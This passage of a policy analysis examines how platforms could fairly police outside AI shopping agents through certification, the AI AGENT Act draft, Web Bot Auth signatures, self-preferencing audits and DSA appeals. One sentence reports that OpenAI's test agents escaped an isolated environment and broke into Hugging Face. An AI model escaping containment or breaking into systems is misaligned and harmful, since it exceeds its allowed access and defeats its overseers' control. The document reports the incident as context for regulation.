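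Zhang and Xu chose the numbers for their simulations to show how the mechanism works and did not estimate them from any real platform. With those numbers, total welfare falls 19.5% short of the ideal under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certified delegation.

User control barely raises the maker's investment, from 1.01 to 1.08, while the best certification standard raises it to 1.96. The maker wouldn't choose to spend that much just to gain access, so the scheme might need subsidies or lower access fees. Certification also beats both alternatives only when the threshold lies between 0.022 and 0.047. A standard that is too lenient adds little to user control, and if it is too strict, makers don't apply and the shop keeps its veto. Nobody knows where that range would lie for a real marketplace.

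A certifier would check a list of requirements instead of a single number. The kettle agent would need to have the shopper's explicit permission, collect only the data it needs, respect limits on how often it sends requests and keep logs that someone could review after a dispute. Its maker would need a plan for stolen credentials and hijacked sessions, and would have to accept responsibility when the agent exceeded its instructions.

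Certification would also apply to particular tasks, so an agent certified to compare kettles wouldn't be certified to pay for one. The shop could still suspend a certified agent for a documented breach. In an emergency, it would have to set a time limit on the suspension and log the technical reasons.

#### Who can certify without a stake

A platform could certify agents efficiently because it knows its own systems best, but it could also set requirements that mainly raise its rivals' costs. A government agency has no shopping assistant of its own to protect but may update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent technical certifiers under public oversight where the platform competes with agent makers. They would accept certification by the platform for low-risk uses where the platform has little reason to exclude anyone.

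Independent certifiers also have conflicts of interest, because they depend on whoever pays them. If agent makers pay and can choose among certifiers, a strict certifier loses business. Credit-rating agencies faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued risky securities paid the agencies to rate them. If platforms pay, certifiers have an incentive to be strict. A levy on both agent makers and platforms, with a public authority assigning the certifier, would weaken both incentives.

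The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, shows how hard it is to write an independence rule. That day, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An incident like that gives platforms a good reason to want evidence about an agent before admitting it.

The bill would let people send registered agents into large platforms "on the same terms as a user," according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agent makers would register with the FTC, and an agent certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply unless shown otherwise.

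The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It would bar the FTC from recognising a certifier that a single platform or agent maker owns or controls, or that earns most of its revenue from one of them. A certifier that earned 40% of its revenue from Amazon and 40% from Google would still qualify.

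The draft is stronger on access, where it would require a platform with its own competing agent to offer other agents a functionally equivalent interface. The platform could charge for heavy use, but only in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. This limit would close the gap that let Meta set its own price after authorities first ordered it to admit chatbots to WhatsApp.

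A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, explain them to the agent's maker and give the maker time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The maker could appeal, but the FTC could restore access only if it found the refusal arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. The platform would therefore still supply most of the evidence.

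Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that certifiers have the methods they would need. Nobody can yet reliably reconstruct why an agent acted as it did, and an agent that misjudged a shopper's wishes may look much like one that favours its maker. The FTC has also become less independent, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of such agencies.

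The bill doesn't settle the dispute over Comet either. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface and doesn't address agents that operate a customer's own browser.

### Credentials

Certification is of little use if a shop can't tell a certified agent from a thief's imitation. The "Agent/" label that Amazon requires doesn't solve this, because any program can send any name.

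Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft. The agent's maker creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The shop fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

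The signature covers the site's name, so a request signed for one shop won't work at another. Someone who intercepted the request could reuse it at the same shop until the signature expired, and the draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so a maker can only remove the key from its published list and wait for each site to refresh its copy.

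A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, but not that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. A thief can publish a key too, and a maker with a bad record can move to a new address. The signature still lets a shop recognise an agent it has dealt with before and build up a record of how that agent behaves.

The method also doesn't identify the shopper, so it supplies only part of a full agent credential. The link to the shopper could build on OAuth, which already lets an app use an account without being given the password. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites that people may visit anonymously, agents should be able to prove that someone authorised them without naming that person.

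The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on the method in October 2025. At its first meeting, the group found that it had no clear view of its scope, according to the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The group was due to submit its specifications for approval by April 2026, but the September text was still a working draft.

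The group's charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes reputation scores and methods for spotting bots that don't sign. Those limits keep the standard simple, but they leave the companies that check signatures to make the most contested decisions, including which signers a shop should trust and what to do with everyone else.

#### Cloudflare

Cloudflare makes many of those decisions for other people's websites. Meunier works there, and Major works at Google. Cloudflare checks these signatures in its firewall and bot-management service, according to *web-bot-auth*, a technical guide to the protocol. The company also sells developers tools for building and hosting agents, including a browser that runs on Cloudflare's machines.

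Cloudflare can therefore earn money both from sites that fear bots and from agent makers that fear being blocked. It could make its hosting more attractive by treating the agents it hosts more leniently than others, though there is no public evidence that it does. In 2025 it told customers in its documentation that its bot detection always identifies its own hosted browser as a bot.

A dispute with Perplexity shows how much Cloudflare's judgment matters. In August 2025 Cloudflare said it had set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers, and that Perplexity's search engine had still answered questions about them in detail. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was disguising its crawlers and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of another company's browser service, and that fetching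 a page at a user's request isn't crawling.

Cloudflare published its test, so outsiders could assess it, which is more than most platforms offer. But Cloudflare both made the accusation and ruled on it, and no outside body heard Perplexity's side before the decision took effect across Cloudflare's network.

The open standard offers some protection against this. An agent's maker can publish a key without anyone's permission, and a shop can check the signature without Cloudflare. The working group's charter also commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks." But a small shop will probably keep whatever settings its security supplier chose, so those defaults matter more than the text of the standard.

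Amazon has a similar conflict on a smaller scale, because one of its employees is helping to write a draft for a registry of signing agents. Companies' engineers write most internet standards, and bias in a public draft is fairly easy to spot, much easier than a biased default inside a company's product.

#### World

World, an identity project, tries to prove that a person is behind an account or an agent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. People look into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the images into a code that shows whether they have registered before. They can then prove to a website that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. In 2026 World released a toolkit that lets people attach this proof to their agents.

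The proof would help with some kinds of abuse. A site like Moltbook, where people registered many agents each, could use it to limit the number of agents per person. But the proof doesn't show that an agent is safe or that it is using its own customer's account, since a thief can register too.

OpenAI's agents increase the demand for ways to tell people from software, and World supplies one. If large sites accepted only World's proof, makers of competing agents would depend on a project whose co-founder runs OpenAI. World could charge them more or give OpenAI's agent an easier connection.

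OpenAI and World are separate, and World's proof concerns the person, so the check doesn't need to treat ChatGPT's agent differently from Anthropic's. The conflict would become more serious if OpenAI ran a large platform of its own and relied on World to decide who could enter.

World's use of biometric data has also caused legal trouble. Spain temporarily banned its scans in March 2024, and Bavaria's data protection authority later ordered it to let people have their iris data deleted. If sites accepted several kinds of proof, nobody would have to rely on one issuer or submit to an iris scan to use an agent.

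### Audits

A credential helps a shop recognise an agent, but it doesn't help the agent's maker find out whether the shop treats the agent fairly. An auditor could compare how the shop treats its own agent with how it treats other people's, provided equal treatment is clearly defined.

Haupt proposes one such check in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, based on research into discrimination by algorithms. It applies to marketplaces that rank their own products alongside others. Comparing positions doesn't show whether a marketplace favors its own products, because they may be better. Forbidding the ranking system to consider who sells a product doesn't work either, because customers may have good reason to prefer the marketplace as a seller.

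Haupt would let ownership affect a product's position only through a sound prediction of how customers will respond, such as how likely they are to buy. If two products have the same prediction in the same circumstances, who owns them should make no difference. Any difference that predicted customer response doesn't explain is self-preferencing.

The definition also applies to blocking if the probability of harm replaces the probability of a sale. In the threshold example, the shop fails Haupt's test because it admitted its own agent's session at a 0.20 chance of harm and blocked an outside agent's session at the same score. A shop that blocked outside agents more often only because their sessions were riskier would pass.

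#### What the platform would have to record

The test works only if the predictions are accurate, meaning that about one in five sessions that score 0.20 turn out to be harmful. A shop can't normally check this for the sessions it blocks, because it never sees what they would have done.

For rankings, Haupt prefers to randomise a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%, and observe what happens. For blocking, the shop could admit a random sample of the sessions it would otherwise block. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, 0.01% is 100 sessions. If they all came from the flagged group, about 57 would be malicious, so the shop would want a low spending limit on all 100.

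The platform would also have to deal with proxies, signals that reveal ownership indirectly. Haupt proposes measuring how closely each signal tracks ownership and publishing a cut-off. Signals above it may be used in the prediction but may not affect the ranking directly.

For example, a data-centre address is a sign of fraud, but it also picks out agents that run in the cloud, such as Muse. Under Haupt's rule, the shop could use the address to estimate the risk of a session, but not as a separate reason to block the session.

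Haupt asks platforms to publish the results in a "Non-Preferencing Card," but the paper doesn't apply the protocol to a real platform. The platform would run the protocol itself, so an auditor would need access to the raw logs to check the work.

#### A paired test

An auditor could first run a simpler test, sending matched pairs of sessions through the same detector. One session in each pair uses the platform's agent and the other uses an outside agent, and both do the same task at the same time of day from the same kind of account. Suppose the detector's true block rates are 2% for the platform's sessions and 5% for the outside agent's.

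The number of pairs depends on how sure the auditor wants to be. A common choice is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The standard approximation for the number of sessions of each kind is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.02)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% choices. The formula gives about 585, and a version for matched pairs gives about 590.

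The comparison depends on the pairs in which the detector treats the two agents differently. In 590 pairs, it would block only the outside agent about 29 times and only the platform's agent about 11 times. If it favored neither agent, those 40 pairs would split roughly in half.

The sample size needs to be set in advance, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. With 100 pairs, the auditor would miss this gap about four times in five, and the platform could truthfully announce that a test had found no significant difference. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 2% versus 3%, would take about 3,800 sessions of each kind.

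#### Why outsiders cannot run it alone

An outsider could send 590 sessions of an independent agent to a marketplace and count the blocks, but would have no useful baseline. The marketplace's own assistant, such as Rufus, is presumably exempt from blocking, so comparing its block rate of zero with a rate of 5% for the independent agent would show only the exemption.

Only the platform can run its own agent's sessions through the detector as though they came from outside. It also has the detector's scores and knows which sessions later turned out to be fraudulent. An outsider would also need hundreds of realistic accounts, and running them might breach the platform's terms.

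The auditor therefore needs legal power to make the platform run the test, as the SEC had when it obtained the Nasdaq dealers' tapes. The test sessions should also be indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested.

Equal block rates would not settle every complaint, because a detector that wrongly stops 30% of both kinds of agent is still a poor one. The platform also knows which signals its detector uses and can design its own agent to avoid them. Publishing guidance on which behaviour triggers a block would reduce that advantage, but too much detail would help thieves.

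### Appeals and reasons

An audit can find a pattern of unfair treatment, but a person who has lost an account needs someone to review their own case. The EU's DSA gives people unusually detailed rights to such a review. Platforms must enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account over something the user posted, it must explain the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can object.

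The user then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. A certified outside body can also review the case, normally within 90 days. The platform pays the body's fee if the user wins, but the outcome doesn't bind the platform.

Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Like the 30% reversal rate in platforms' own reviews, this figure is not an error rate. Outside bodies see only a tiny fraction of the decisions that users contest with the platforms.

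#### How far these rights reach agents

These duties mostly concern what users post. A shop that slows page loading for an agent or ends its session has not removed a post, so it can argue that it owes no explanation. The law is less clear when a shop bans a shopper for using an agent. The DSA's list of restrictions includes account suspensions, but a platform must give reasons only if it objects to information the user provided, and using an agent may not count as providing information.

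The Act also doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising. That is sensible for spam, but the platform is the first to decide what counts as spam.

Speed is another difficulty. A decision after 90 days doesn't help a shopper who needs a kettle now, and few people would bring a case over one failed purchase. It would make more sense for the agent's maker to appeal on behalf of all its customers, which is the approach the AI AGENT Act takes.

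American law has no general equivalent of these duties. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the FTC could use its existing power over deceptive practices against a company that promises its subscribers full access and then secretly degrades their agents. That could expose hidden blocking, but it would do nothing about a shop that openly bans agents, because its customers know about the ban.

#### Yearly audits

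The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform must publish the report and respond to its recommendations. But the platform still chooses the auditor it pays, and agent makers might do the same with certifiers.

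These audits check whether a platform complies with the DSA, which contains no general duty to treat competitors' agents equally. They also miss things within their scope. X's risk reports left out Grok when the company was already subject to yearly audits.

The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. To stop a platform from counting only successful appeals as errors, an auditor could insist that human reviewers check a random sample of decisions, including ones no one appealed. Extending this requirement to bot detection would give agent makers an error rate for the first time.

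#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board as a voluntary form of outside review. It funds the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. The trust gives members some protection from Meta's managers, but the Board still depends on Meta for future funding.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decision about a particular post, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations. The dispute settlement bodies certified under the EU's Digital Services Act can take many more cases, but their decisions don't bind the platform.

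In 2022 the Board, which Meta funds, received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 case decisions, nine of which overturned Meta's original decision. The reversals show that the Board is willing to disagree with Meta, but reveal little about how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses cases that are difficult or important.

The Board has also examined unequal enforcement. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on cross-check, a Meta programme that gave millions of prominent accounts extra protection from the usual penalties. The Board said Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, including when the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension. After a longer inquiry, it concluded in December 2022 that cross-check appeared to serve business interests more directly than human rights, and it recommended changes.

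That conclusion was unusually frank, but the inquiry began only after documents leaked. The Board could not find a hidden exemption in records Meta hadn't shown it. It also has no say over whether rival chatbots may use WhatsApp or how Meta detects outside agents. A similar body for agents would need a legal right to inspect the detector's records and the power to order a platform to admit an agent as well as restore a post.

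### Where each check applies

The table shows what each check could do at the four steps of policing, assuming that the platform has to cooperate with it.

| Check | Writing the rule | Granting and pricing access | Detecting agents | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Puts a published standard in place of the platform's discretion | Secures access, but needs a separate limit on fees | Gives certified agents a route around the detector, but doesn't help others | Requires evidence before the platform suspends a certified agent |
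| Credentials | None, since a platform can still ban agents that sign | Lets the platform set limits for each maker | Make impersonation harder, but don't identify agents that stay silent | Let the platform penalise the agent's maker instead of the shopper |
| Audits | Can test whether a neutral-looking rule mainly affects rivals | Can compare fees with costs | Can compare block rates and scores for matched sessions | Can compare penalties for the same conduct |
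| Appeals and reasons | Little, unless the reviewer can strike down a rule | Can challenge a refusal that the platform discloses | Correct individual errors that people know about | Can restore accounts, though often slowly |
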